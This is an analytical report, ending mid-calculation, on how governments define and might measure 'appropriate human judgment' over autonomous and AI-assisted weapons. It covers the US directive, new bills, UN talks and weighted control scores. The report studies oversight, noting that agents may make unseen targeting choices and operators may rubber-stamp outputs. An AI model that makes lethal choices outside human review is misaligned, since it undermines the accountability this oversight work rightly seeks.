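# Measuring human judgment over opaque and changing military AI

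## What the rules require and which systems they cover

An autonomous weapon can pick out a target and attack it without a person choosing that target. Warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles have worked this way for decades. Machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, has widened the range of things such weapons can recognize. It has also produced software that proposes targets but leaves the choice to people. Governments have mostly responded by requiring people to exercise enough judgment, or keep enough control, over the use of force, whatever the machine does. None of the main policy texts contains a method for telling whether someone exercised enough judgment.

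Judgment is a person's informed assessment of whether force should be used, control is the power to direct or stop the weapon, and a person can have either without the other.

### The US standard and its three classes of weapon

The main US text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It took effect on January 25, 2023, replacing a 2012 version that Human Rights Watch (2023) says it did not radically change. Its central rule requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators run or supervise the system, and commanders authorize its use and set its limits. The directive's glossary defines "failure", "target selection" and "operating state", but not "judgment" or "appropriate". US officials describe "appropriate"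 as deliberately flexible.

The rule governs weapon design. A weapon complies if it *allows* judgment, whether or not the operator exercises any in a given case. The training provisions come closer to addressing actual conduct, since the military services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment, but the services certify only the training. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the machine's performance. It has no equivalent provision for human performance.

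The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, which in a semi-autonomous weapon is an operator. The machine may find and track objects, point them out to the operator, time the firing and guide the munition to the target, provided that the operator still decides which targets to engage. The operator may also choose a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the crews chose.

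An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset that does not need an operator's approval to engage a target but lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. They do not depend on how advanced the software is, so an old air-defence gun with simple electronics can be autonomous, while a weapon built around a large neural network can be semi-autonomous.

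Public discussion tends to describe a human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively. The directive does not use the phrases or require a human in the loop. In NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official maintained that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive has a class for weapons that select and engage targets with no operator input after activation, and it permits them under certain conditions. The Congressional Research Service reads the standard as calling for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not necessarily manual control of it. On that reading, a commander can meet the standard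 before launch.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion makes it unclear whether the directive covers targeting software. If the software is part of a weapon, it falls under the semi-autonomous class, which expressly includes pointing out potential targets to operators. If it is a separate program whose output someone passes to an artillery unit, it may fall outside the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that the definition of a weapon system would have to change to include a software-run "kill chain" (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) in its own right. NOTUS reports that commercial language models such as Claude and ChatGPT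 can already help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the war in Iran.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for operational use. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

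At the first review, the officials verify that the design includes what commanders and operators will need to exercise appropriate judgment. At the second, they verify that the system's capabilities, interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" that judgment. A demonstration requires evidence, but the directive specifies no test, sample of operators or score, so the three officials must decide for themselves what counts as evidence. They also check that the weapon keeps its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that someone will monitor for changes in its environment, data and use.

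Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

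The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver. A modified weapon needs a new review only if it differs substantially from the version the officials approved.

A semi-autonomous weapon that is exempt from the review must still allow appropriate levels of judgment, but none of the three officials has to verify that it does. That job falls to the ordinary acquisition process and the service that owns the weapon. The exemption makes sense if selecting each target guarantees that a person exercises judgment. But if people can select targets without exercising much judgment, the exemption covers some of the weapons that most need checking.

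### Where the rules stand in December 2026

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to issue an updated version of the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The 90-day deadline fell on September 3. According to CSIS, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle.

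The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each term. It defines controllability, for instance, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, which is control in the sense given above. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment".

The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. By law it must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons, but that notice is not a public release. The 2023 text therefore remains the public standard. A bill before the Senate in June would write the directive's key phrase into law without defining it.

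American allies use similar phrases with different nouns. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, lists several. The November 2024 version of the British Ministry of Defence's rules on AI calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the ministry's wider doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", words that also appear in the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The nouns would matter to anyone designing a test, because someone who watches a screen with a hand near the stop button is plausibly exercising oversight, and has some control, but may have formed no view about whether the strike is right.

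United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, have not settled the wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented agreement to negotiate such rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). An expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text whose legal form remains open. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the mandate was weakened on the last night, when "negotiate" became "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. The final mandate, to "elaborate, by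 consensus, an instrument", does not commit states to any particular form of human judgment or control.

### Two invented systems

Two imaginary systems serve as examples throughout. The first, a recommendation system, combines drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and shows an operator one proposed target at a time, with a location, a label such as "rocket launcher" and a confidence score. The operator approves or rejects each proposal, and nothing fires without approval. As part of a weapon system, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

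The second is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, a commander sets the area it may search, how long it may fly, the type of target it may strike and the conditions in which it may act. After launch, it has no contact with anyone. It is autonomous because the commander specifies a type of target, which is not a specific target group. It cannot be operator-supervised either, because it has no link to an operator, and it needs senior review. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within its commander's intentions, the directive also requires it to break off or get further input from an operator, and this munition can only break off.

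The two systems show that a person can have control without exercising judgment, or the reverse. The operator of the recommendation system has complete control over every strike but may approve forty proposals in a row without properly looking at any of them. The munition's commander has no control after launch but may have spent two hours beforehand studying the area, the civilian traffic and the munition's known errors.

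### Opacity and change

A system is opaque if nobody can reliably tell from its design or its own explanation why it produced a particular output. Suppose the recommendation system labels a truck as a rocket launcher with a confidence of 0.91. A neural network computed that score using millions of numbers set during training, and no single number stands for "launch rail" or "camouflage net". The network may have responded to the launcher, or to the kind of muddy track that launchers happened to be on in the training images. The software can add a sentence of explanation or highlight part of the image, but either may seem plausible without showing what the network actually did.

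Engineers can test an opaque system by running it on ten thousand labelled images and counting its mistakes. But they cannot look inside it to see whether today's output is wrong, so the operator has to check that output against other evidence. The munition's commander has no output to check and must rely on a forecast of how the munition will behave in conditions no one has yet seen.

The directive addresses the problem only loosely. Designers must provide, where "appropriate", technology that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status", which is much easier, because a display can show that the sensor is working and the target is locked without showing why the software chose it. The directive does not rule out opaque models as such.

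Opacity and change are separate difficulties, and a system can have either one without the other. Four cases need to be distinguished because an assessment made before fielding goes out of date differently in each.

1. A frozen model in familiar conditions. Its parameters stay as they were at release, and it meets the kinds of scene on which testers tried it. What testers learned about it, and what operators learned in training, continues to hold.
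2. A model that its developers update periodically. They retrain it and issue a new version, so that behaviour changes on known dates and testers can compare the old version with the new. Operators, however, bring along habits they formed on the old one. An update that makes fewer errors overall may also make errors in new places, where nobody has learned to look.
3. A model that learns in operation, which is known as continual learning. It adjusts itself to new data while in service, without a separately approved release. Last month's test describes a system that no longer exists in quite that form, and two units that began as identical copies can come to behave differently.
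4. A frozen model in a changed environment. The enemy paints its launchers, snow falls, or farmers bring out machinery that the training images did not include. The software is the same down to the last digit and its version number has not moved, yet its error rate may have doubled.

Periodic updates and continual learning are both post-fielding changes, meaning changes in the system's own behaviour after it enters service. A change in the system's environment does not count as one, and it is easy to miss because the developers have done nothing that would prompt a new test.

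Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* listed four issues for the Pentagon to resolve, including how senior review should handle retrained models. The revised directive treats some change as desirable. It requires testers to confirm that the algorithms of an AI-equipped weapon "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". NSPM-11 guards against silent updates by requiring that no company be able to materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A munition that learns from its own flights would raise a different problem, because no company would be making the change.

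Opacity makes it harder to assess systems that are updated or that keep learning. Engineers have to find the differences between two versions of an opaque model by experiment, because they can't read how either version reaches its outputs and list what changed. They will find only the differences that their experiments happen to trigger.

### Proxy measures, validity and pass marks

Nobody can observe judgment directly, so an evaluator has to use a proxy measure, such as the number of seconds an operator spends on each recommendation. A proxy's validity is the degree to which it tracks what it is meant to measure. Viewing time has some validity, since a person who approves a strike in one second has probably not assessed it, but a long pause may only mean that the video was slow to load. A pass mark is the lowest value the evaluator accepts as showing enough judgment, such as ten or thirty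 seconds. Evidence about validity cannot determine the pass mark, because even with a perfect measure of judgment, someone would still have to decide how much judgment a strike requires.

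## Why no one has defined how much judgment is enough

The United States' mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the wording of the US standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the UN talks in Geneva, gives the full reasoning. It explains the 2012 version of the directive, but the key phrase has not changed since, and the Congressional Research Service still relied on the paper in March 2026 to explain what "appropriate" means.

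### The case for flexibility

In the US view, the appropriate level of judgment can differ across weapons, domains (such as land and sea), types of warfare, and even the functions of a single weapon. The paper's main examples are missile defences, namely the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot system on land. These can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. If a sailor had to approve each shot, the missile might arrive first. US officials expect more such cases as engineers improve autonomous functions.

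They also argue that fixed standards would soon be obsolete. A design that would be indiscriminate with today's technology might put fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives once the technology improves. The United States therefore prefers that states exchange experience and review each new weapon under the general principles of the law of war. The two most relevant principles here are distinction, which allows attacks only on military targets, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

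According to the paper, an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment", even if the operator controls every function of the weapon. Automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the situation. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control but still gets the result they wanted. For reasons like these, the United States objects to treating human control as an end in itself.

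The argument from variety rules out a single threshold for all weapons, but not a separate threshold for each one. Speed limits, for example, are set as numbers even though they differ between motorways and school streets. The argument from obsolescence works better against rules about equipment, such as a required type of display, than against rules about people. A requirement that operators catch a certain share of the machine's mistakes would still make sense after the machine improved, although testers would have to measure that share again. Regular revision, such as the yearly review the White House has ordered, would also help. The example of the button-pressing operator shows that US officials think judgment can fall too low, but they do not explain how much is enough.

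### The same gap under other adjectives

Article 36, a British non-profit that coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", had started from much the same operator in 2016. In a background paper for the UN talks, it argued that a person who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have human control in any substantive sense. When critics complained that "meaningful" was vague, Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are just as vague until someone specifies what human control must include. It treats the adjective as a placeholder for a standard that states have yet to negotiate.

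It proposed four elements for that standard:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings;
- timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene;
- accountability.

Each element needs its own threshold, and Article 36 did not set any. It gives the example of an attack on a group of fighting vehicles. If the vehicles are in a small area that the commander knows well, one decision may reasonably cover them all. As they spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about the places where the weapon might strike, and at some point knows too little to make a legal judgment. According to Article 36, the law alone does not fix that point.

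Lawyers disagree even about whether the law requires a person to make the judgment. The treaty rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The advocacy group Article 36 argues that these must be people, who therefore have to assess each attack. The law professor Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the rules require a particular analysis, which future weapons might carry out as well as people do. States have not agreed on either reading. Adopting Article 36's would establish that people must make the judgment, but not how good that judgment must be.

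Some supporters of a binding minimum want a treaty that varies the required human involvement by weapon and setting. By default, a person would have to choose each target. States would agree on exceptions, such as for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, where a supervisor with a veto might be enough. This would answer the American complaint about one-size-fits-all rules, and any state that wanted less human involvement would have to make its case to the others. But an operator could satisfy the default rule by glancing at a machine's list and picking a target from it, so the rule would set a minimum for control but not for judgment. The treaty would also need rules, with their own thresholds, on training and on how well the machine's choices are explained.

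### What the directive tells officials to measure

The Department of Defense's measurement requirements mostly concern the weapon itself. The directive requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against an adaptive enemy and is robust enough to limit failures. Several offices share this work.

| Office | What it must measure, specify or verify |
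|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Metrics for developmental testing, safety certification and reliability, with particular attention to unintended engagements |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Standards for realistic operational tests and for collecting data after fielding |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Testable requirements for the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, written together with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
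| Military services | Tests of each weapon and of later changes to it; certification of operators' training |
| Senior reviewers | Before fielding, evidence that the weapon, its interface, its doctrine and its training allow appropriate judgment |

An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including excessive collateral damage. Counting these would reveal some failures of judgment, since the directive lists human error among the causes of failure. But the count depends on what the operator intended. For example, a recommendation system might label a farm truck as a rocket launcher, and the operator might approve the strike without looking. A tester could classify the strike as unintended because the operator meant to hit a launcher, or as intended because the operator approved that target. If the tester classifies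 it as intended, the operator's inattention will not show up in the count.

The first of the five ethical principles commits personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using AI. The directive orders "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles, which in effect means a testable requirement for judgment, but it does not contain one. Officials may have written one since, but it has not become the accepted meaning of the standard. The Congressional Research Service did not mention one in March 2026, and neither did Just Security in July, when it reported that the standard had no formal or agreed definition.

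### Why judgment resists measurement

It is hard to define how much judgment is enough, partly because judgment has several parts. Operators need to know about the target, its surroundings and the machine. They need to weigh what they know before they decide, and they need the authority to act on their conclusion, including by refusing to strike. A well-informed operator may have stopped thinking by the sixth hour of a shift, and a thoughtful junior officer may feel unable to reject a target that a general wants destroyed. A single score would require deciding how far a strength in one part can make up for a weakness in another. An article on The Cove makes a related distinction between following the procedure and still thinking clearly despite pressure to accept the machine's recommendation.

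How to weigh the parts depends on what the judgment is for. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) traces disagreements over where and how people should exercise judgment to differences in aim, including safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. People with different aims could grade the same operator very differently. Someone who cares mainly about safety would ask how many bad strikes the operator prevents, and might remove the operator if the machine did better alone. If the main concern were dignity, they would want a person to consider each decision to kill, even if that prevented no errors.

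Davidovic suggests a minimum that might serve all these aims: human judgment should be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. The operator who approves everything by reflex would presumably fail this test. But Davidovic acknowledges that philosophers and lawyers disagree about what makes an explanation or justification adequate, so testers would still need a way to decide the less obvious cases.

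Many targeting decisions also have no agreed right answer. Someone may eventually find out whether a truck was a rocket launcher. But whether the likely deaths of three civilians would be excessive compared with the value of destroying it legally depends on what a reasonable commander would decide, and two reasonable commanders may disagree. A panel of experienced officers could supply an answer key, but operators' scores would then measure how far they agreed with the panel. Testers can't simply judge a decision by the strike's outcome either, because a careful commander's strike may kill civilians if a bus unexpectedly turns onto an empty road, while a careless commander's strike may happen to harm no civilians.

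In most strikes, no one person makes the whole decision. The US working paper, using a scheme from the chair of the UN talks, divides it among four "touch points" between people and machines: research and development, testing and review, deployment and command, and use, which includes calling off an attack. In a statement that Jensen quotes, the United Kingdom has also argued that human control comes from the cumulative effect of safeguards throughout a weapon's life.

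The article on The Cove describes a commander with ninety seconds to authorize a strike. An ally's model has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent sixteen hours studying activity around the target, and the commander's own legal adviser has thirty seconds to give advice. Timing only the commander would leave out the staff's sixteen hours. But if an evaluator counted those hours, the commander would get credit for work the commander had no time to check. There is no accepted way to add such contributions together.

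Judgments also go out of date. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation twenty minutes after reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the commander's decision to attack the formation covers each tank individually. The United States accepts that an attack on an authorized target can be unintended if the facts change significantly after the authorization, for instance because of a ceasefire. The loitering munition's commander cannot update the decision after launch.

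Software may take over some of the choices that lead to a strike. Davidovic considers agents built on large language models, which can plan and carry out a series of steps without instructions for each one. An agent that combines battlefield data might choose which sensors to use, resolve conflicts between reports, and decide when to consult a person. It is unclear how far armed forces have fielded such agents, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for them in battle management, up to and including "kill chain execution". Before an operator saw a proposed target, the agent would have made many of the choices that led to that target rather than another. Davidovic concludes that, for the foreseeable future, armed forces cannot justifiably use agents in this role when lives are at stake. Even if a person still makes the final decision, as critics could argue, testing that person's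 judgment would reveal nothing about the agent's earlier choices.

Opacity also makes it harder to tell whether an operator who agrees with the machine checked the target or simply went along. If the machine's reasons were readable, a tester could compare them with the operator's. With an opaque system, the tester can see only that the two answers match. The record of approvals may not help either. Suppose that 95 percent of the machine's recommendations are correct, errors are independent, and an operator sees 20 recommendations in a shift. The chance that the machine makes no errors in a shift is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. On such a shift, an operator who approves everything without looking leaves the same record as one who examines every target and gets them all right. If the machine is 99 percent accurate, the chance rises to about 82 percent. So as the machine becomes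 more accurate, ordinary operations give a tester fewer chances to tell the two operators apart.

An operator's disagreement with an AI agent can be just as hard to interpret. As Davidovic points out, an agent that remembers past operations may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer. The observer cannot easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake, so cannot tell whether an operator who overruled it showed insight. In 2018, US officials acknowledged that opacity raises problems of trust and accountability, and pointed to a Pentagon research project on AI systems that could explain their reasoning. Such explanations would help a tester only if they were accurate.

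Any result also applies only to the version of the machine tested. Operators who catch eight out of ten of version 4's mistakes may catch fewer of version 5's. The directive requires more tests when the weapon changes, and the Congressional Research Service reads this to include changes made by machine learning. Those tests must show that the weapon's safety features still work and that it still avoids unintended engagements. The services must review their training from time to time, but the directive doesn't require them to reassess operators because the software has changed.

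Secrecy prevents outsiders from learning how officials have dealt with any of these problems. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. After the 2023 revision, officials refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Courts have given meaning to vague words such as "reasonable" by publishing decisions that later courts can follow or reject, but the public has no comparable decisions on what "appropriate" means. Congress should know more, because until the end of 2029 the Pentagon must report annually to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, though these reports need not cover semi-autonomous recommendation systems.

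### The comparison with pilots and doctors

Examiners regularly test the judgment of pilots and doctors without a general measure of it, so a sceptic might argue that these obstacles don't prevent judgment from being tested. A flight examiner can reduce the engine to idle, announce that it has failed, and watch where the candidate tries to land. Examiners in medicine hire actors to present every candidate with the same symptoms, then ask the candidate to explain a diagnosis. Both need realistic cases and a shared idea of how a competent person would handle them, but they don't have to define how much judgment is enough in aviation or medicine as a whole.

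This is a good reason to start testing without a general definition. Examiners can test the parts of judgment separately, with knowledge on paper and decisions in a simulator. Because weapons vary, operators could qualify on particular types, as airline pilots do with aircraft. Airlines also train crews together, and examiners could assess a shared decision in the same way, but only if everyone who shares it is in the simulator. The engineers who trained a targeting model would not be. A military could publish its standards and keep the test scenarios secret, much as medical boards do with their exam questions. The directive's closest equivalent to a licence is the services' certification of training, which does not require operators to pass an examination.

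The lack of agreed answers is harder to overcome. Aviation and medical examiners can draw on decades of accident reports and patient records, which show what kinds of decisions tend to end badly. After a strike in enemy territory, nobody may ever establish who was in the building. Enemies also adapt to what operators have learned, whereas engine failures do not. And even perfect records would not show how many civilian deaths a military objective can justify. Doctors also face disputes about values, such as whether to operate on a very frail patient, and an examiner can pass either answer if the candidate reasons well. Military examiners could do the same, failing an operator for plainly bad reasoning without deciding which of two defensible answers was better.

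Licensing also offers little help with opaque software that keeps changing. A pilot can usually check one instrument against another, and manufacturers change cockpits slowly enough for airlines to retrain their crews. An operator of military AI may have no independent way to check a recommendation, and the software may change between the examination and the next shift. Medical examinations do not provide a ready-made solution, because doctors who use opaque diagnostic software have the same problem.

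A licence also shows only what someone is able to do. A surgeon who passed every examination may still be careless sometimes, and hospitals check patient records and case reviews for lapses. Likewise, an operator who did well in the simulator may approve a whole night of real strikes without looking at them.

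## Checklists and weighted scores

The simplest substitute for measuring judgment is checking whether the conditions for it are present. An inspector can find out whether operators had a working screen, enough time and a way to refuse, even without knowing what they were thinking. Most proposals for human control of weapons, including Article 36's, list such conditions.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, use a list by the legal researchers Boutin and Woodcock. Under it, people should understand how the system works and interacts with its surroundings, and be able to monitor its reliability and confirm that it is usable. Someone should define and validate the rules of use and the mission's objectives, targets and restrictions. People should also be able to exercise judgment about whether the use of force complies with the law. An inspector would find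 it hard to check this last item directly, because the other items are meant to serve as proxies for judgment.

Madison and colleagues think that ordinary Army practice already meets these conditions to an acceptable degree. In a confirmation briefing, for example, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent so the commander can correct misunderstandings before anyone acts. An inspector who listens to the briefing learns more than whether it took place. A targeting model could generate a similar restatement, but if the model is opaque, the restatement would be weak evidence of what the model will do.

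### The six requirements in S. 4682

On June 4, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It would require the Pentagon's autonomous weapons and AI capabilities to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The bill defines this as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human agency". This covers understanding the context in which the weapon operates, supervising or stopping its use of force, and ensuring that it complies with the law.

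People are normally responsible for what they do or fail to do. Under this definition, however, an operator has responsibility before doing anything, and satisfies the definition even if they never use it. The bill does not define "informed human agency" or "judgment".

Its six design requirements are more concrete.

| Requirement | What an inspector could observe | What would remain opinion |
|---|---|---|
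| Operators can supervise the weapon during a mission | Whether the link and display work, and how many weapons each operator watches | Whether watching that many counts as supervision |
| Commanders or operators can intervene in or terminate the use of force | How often an abort command works in trials, and how long it takes | Whether an operator would notice a problem in time |
| Fail-safes enable manual control when the system is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack | Whether manual control works when testers jam the system | Whether someone who has only been watching could take over competently |
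| Operators have sufficient information about the system's status and "decision logic" | What the screen displays | Whether the explanations are accurate, and how much information is sufficient |
| The system keeps records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions | Whether reviewers can reconstruct a test engagement from the log | Which data are relevant, and what an operator was thinking when approving a target |
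| The system operates consistently with the law, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | Whether lawyers reviewed the weapon, and what they concluded | Whether the expected civilian harm from a particular strike would be excessive |

Experiments with operators, but not inspections of the equipment, could settle some of the questions in the last column, such as whether people notice problems in time.

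Opacity mainly affects the two requirements that mention decision logic. The imaginary recommendation system could log the drone image, the software version, the label and the confidence score, but not the reason for the score. An inspector could still tick the box for records if the developer treated the score as the decision logic.

All six requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". If the most accurate model available is opaque, its developer can argue that no better explanation is practicable. The requirement to inform operators would then be weakest for the systems that operators find hardest to understand.

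The requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control have a further qualifier, "when appropriate given system design". The imaginary loitering munition has no contact with anyone after launch, so its manufacturer could say that none of the three is appropriate given its design. The manufacturer could thus avoid all three requirements by leaving out the radio link.

Without this qualifier, the bill might rule out any missile that can't be recalled after launch. Manual control also depends on a link that an enemy may cut by jamming the drone. But Congress could require the designer to explain in writing why a link was impracticable. An inspector could assess that explanation more easily than decide what is "appropriate" in general.

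The bill provides for testing people as well as equipment. Operators would take regular proficiency assessments in identifying targets, assessing threats and carrying out engagements manually, so that they could work without the autonomous system. These skills matter for judgment because an operator who can't recognize a rocket launcher is unlikely to notice when the software mislabels a truck as one. But an operator who identifies targets well alone may still defer to a machine, and the bill doesn't require assessors to test for that.

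After a software update or a change in the environment, the system may make different mistakes even though the checklist looks the same. The bill would separately require new tests of autonomous weapons after significant changes of either kind.

### The HALO Act and the Senate's defence bill

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (S. 4697), followed on June 8. It would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritize or engage targets, so it would treat the recommendation system as part of a weapon. It would require interfaces that make a designated commander exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment and control", whereas Kelly's bill would require systems to enable people to exercise responsibility.

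It is unclear how an interface could do that. Software can block firing until someone has waited thirty seconds, opened the video and typed a reason, and an inspector can confirm that each step works. But a bored operator can complete every step while thinking about something else. The bill's review provisions also use a weaker standard. Before fielding, senior officials would verify only that the system had been shown to *allow* the commander to exercise judgment.

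The HALO Act would also make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. An inspector could easily check whether the record named someone. But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with operational or administrative command authority over the weapon. That officer might be a general who never saw the target, so the name would show whom to hold accountable but not whether that person assessed the strike.

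Other provisions are easier to check. Each system would have to complete its engagements within a set time and area and against a set group of targets, or stop until people had evaluated the problem. An uncrewed weapon that lost communications could engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. Because the wording covers types of target as well as individual targets, it is unclear whether the loitering munition could attack a particular launcher when its commander had selected only launchers in general.

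The HALO Act comes closest to measuring judgment in its testing provisions. Testers "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject or challenge recommendations, but they "shall" verify that the machine works as anticipated in realistic conditions. A programme short of time or money could therefore legally skip examining the operators.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the rules largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and incorporate substantial parts of Kelly's. They contain essentially the same six conditions. They would also require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate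 levels of human judgment", which goes further than the current directive's requirement that weapons allow it.

The provision's six conditions are standards for systems, although the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the provision as specifying "standards for human judgment". An inspector could find all six satisfied without learning whether personnel had exercised any judgment. The Coons-Reed bill has a more demanding condition, that operators remain able to detect unintended behaviour and have a means of deactivating the system. To check whether operators can detect such behaviour, testers would have to make the system behave in unintended ways and see whether operators noticed.

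The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that the covered systems worked as expected. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Inspectors need time to run trials even when the checklist is clear, and a smaller office might have to rely more on paperwork.

The committee approved the defence bill in June by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. The House text was much weaker on autonomous weapons. It directed the Pentagon only to review its policies on these weapons and on AI-enabled targeting, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

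On December 8, 2026, the House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page final text of the defence bill. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day. The Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including temporary government funding, so the two chambers still seemed to disagree about how to pass it. Neither had passed the final text by then. The Senate committee's six conditions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the act that Congress passes and the president signs.

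### Turning the list into a score

A checklist treats a condition as either present or absent, but most conditions are matters of degree. An evaluator can instead score each item from 0 to 1, take a weighted average, and compare it with a pass mark. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) do this in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* for software that states use to attack computer networks and that chooses its own targets. They call the average a measure of "meaningful human control".

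| Item | Weight | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | Nobody documented the system's behaviour before deployment | Someone has characterized its behaviour across all intended conditions |
| Prediction | 0.25 | The state deploying it cannot tell how it will select targets | The state can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | A designated operator can abort at any time |
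| Time to intervene | 0.10 | An action becomes irreversible as soon as it is visible | Hours or more pass before it becomes irreversible |
| Audit | 0.10 | No record of individual actions survives | An outside body can review a complete record |

Override has the largest weight because European Union law and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross emphasize the ability to stop a system. Nayak and colleagues found no published expert survey that gives numerical weights for these items, and they call their own weights illustrative.

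Suppose a system scores 1 on everything except time to intervene, where it scores 0. Its total is:

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.90

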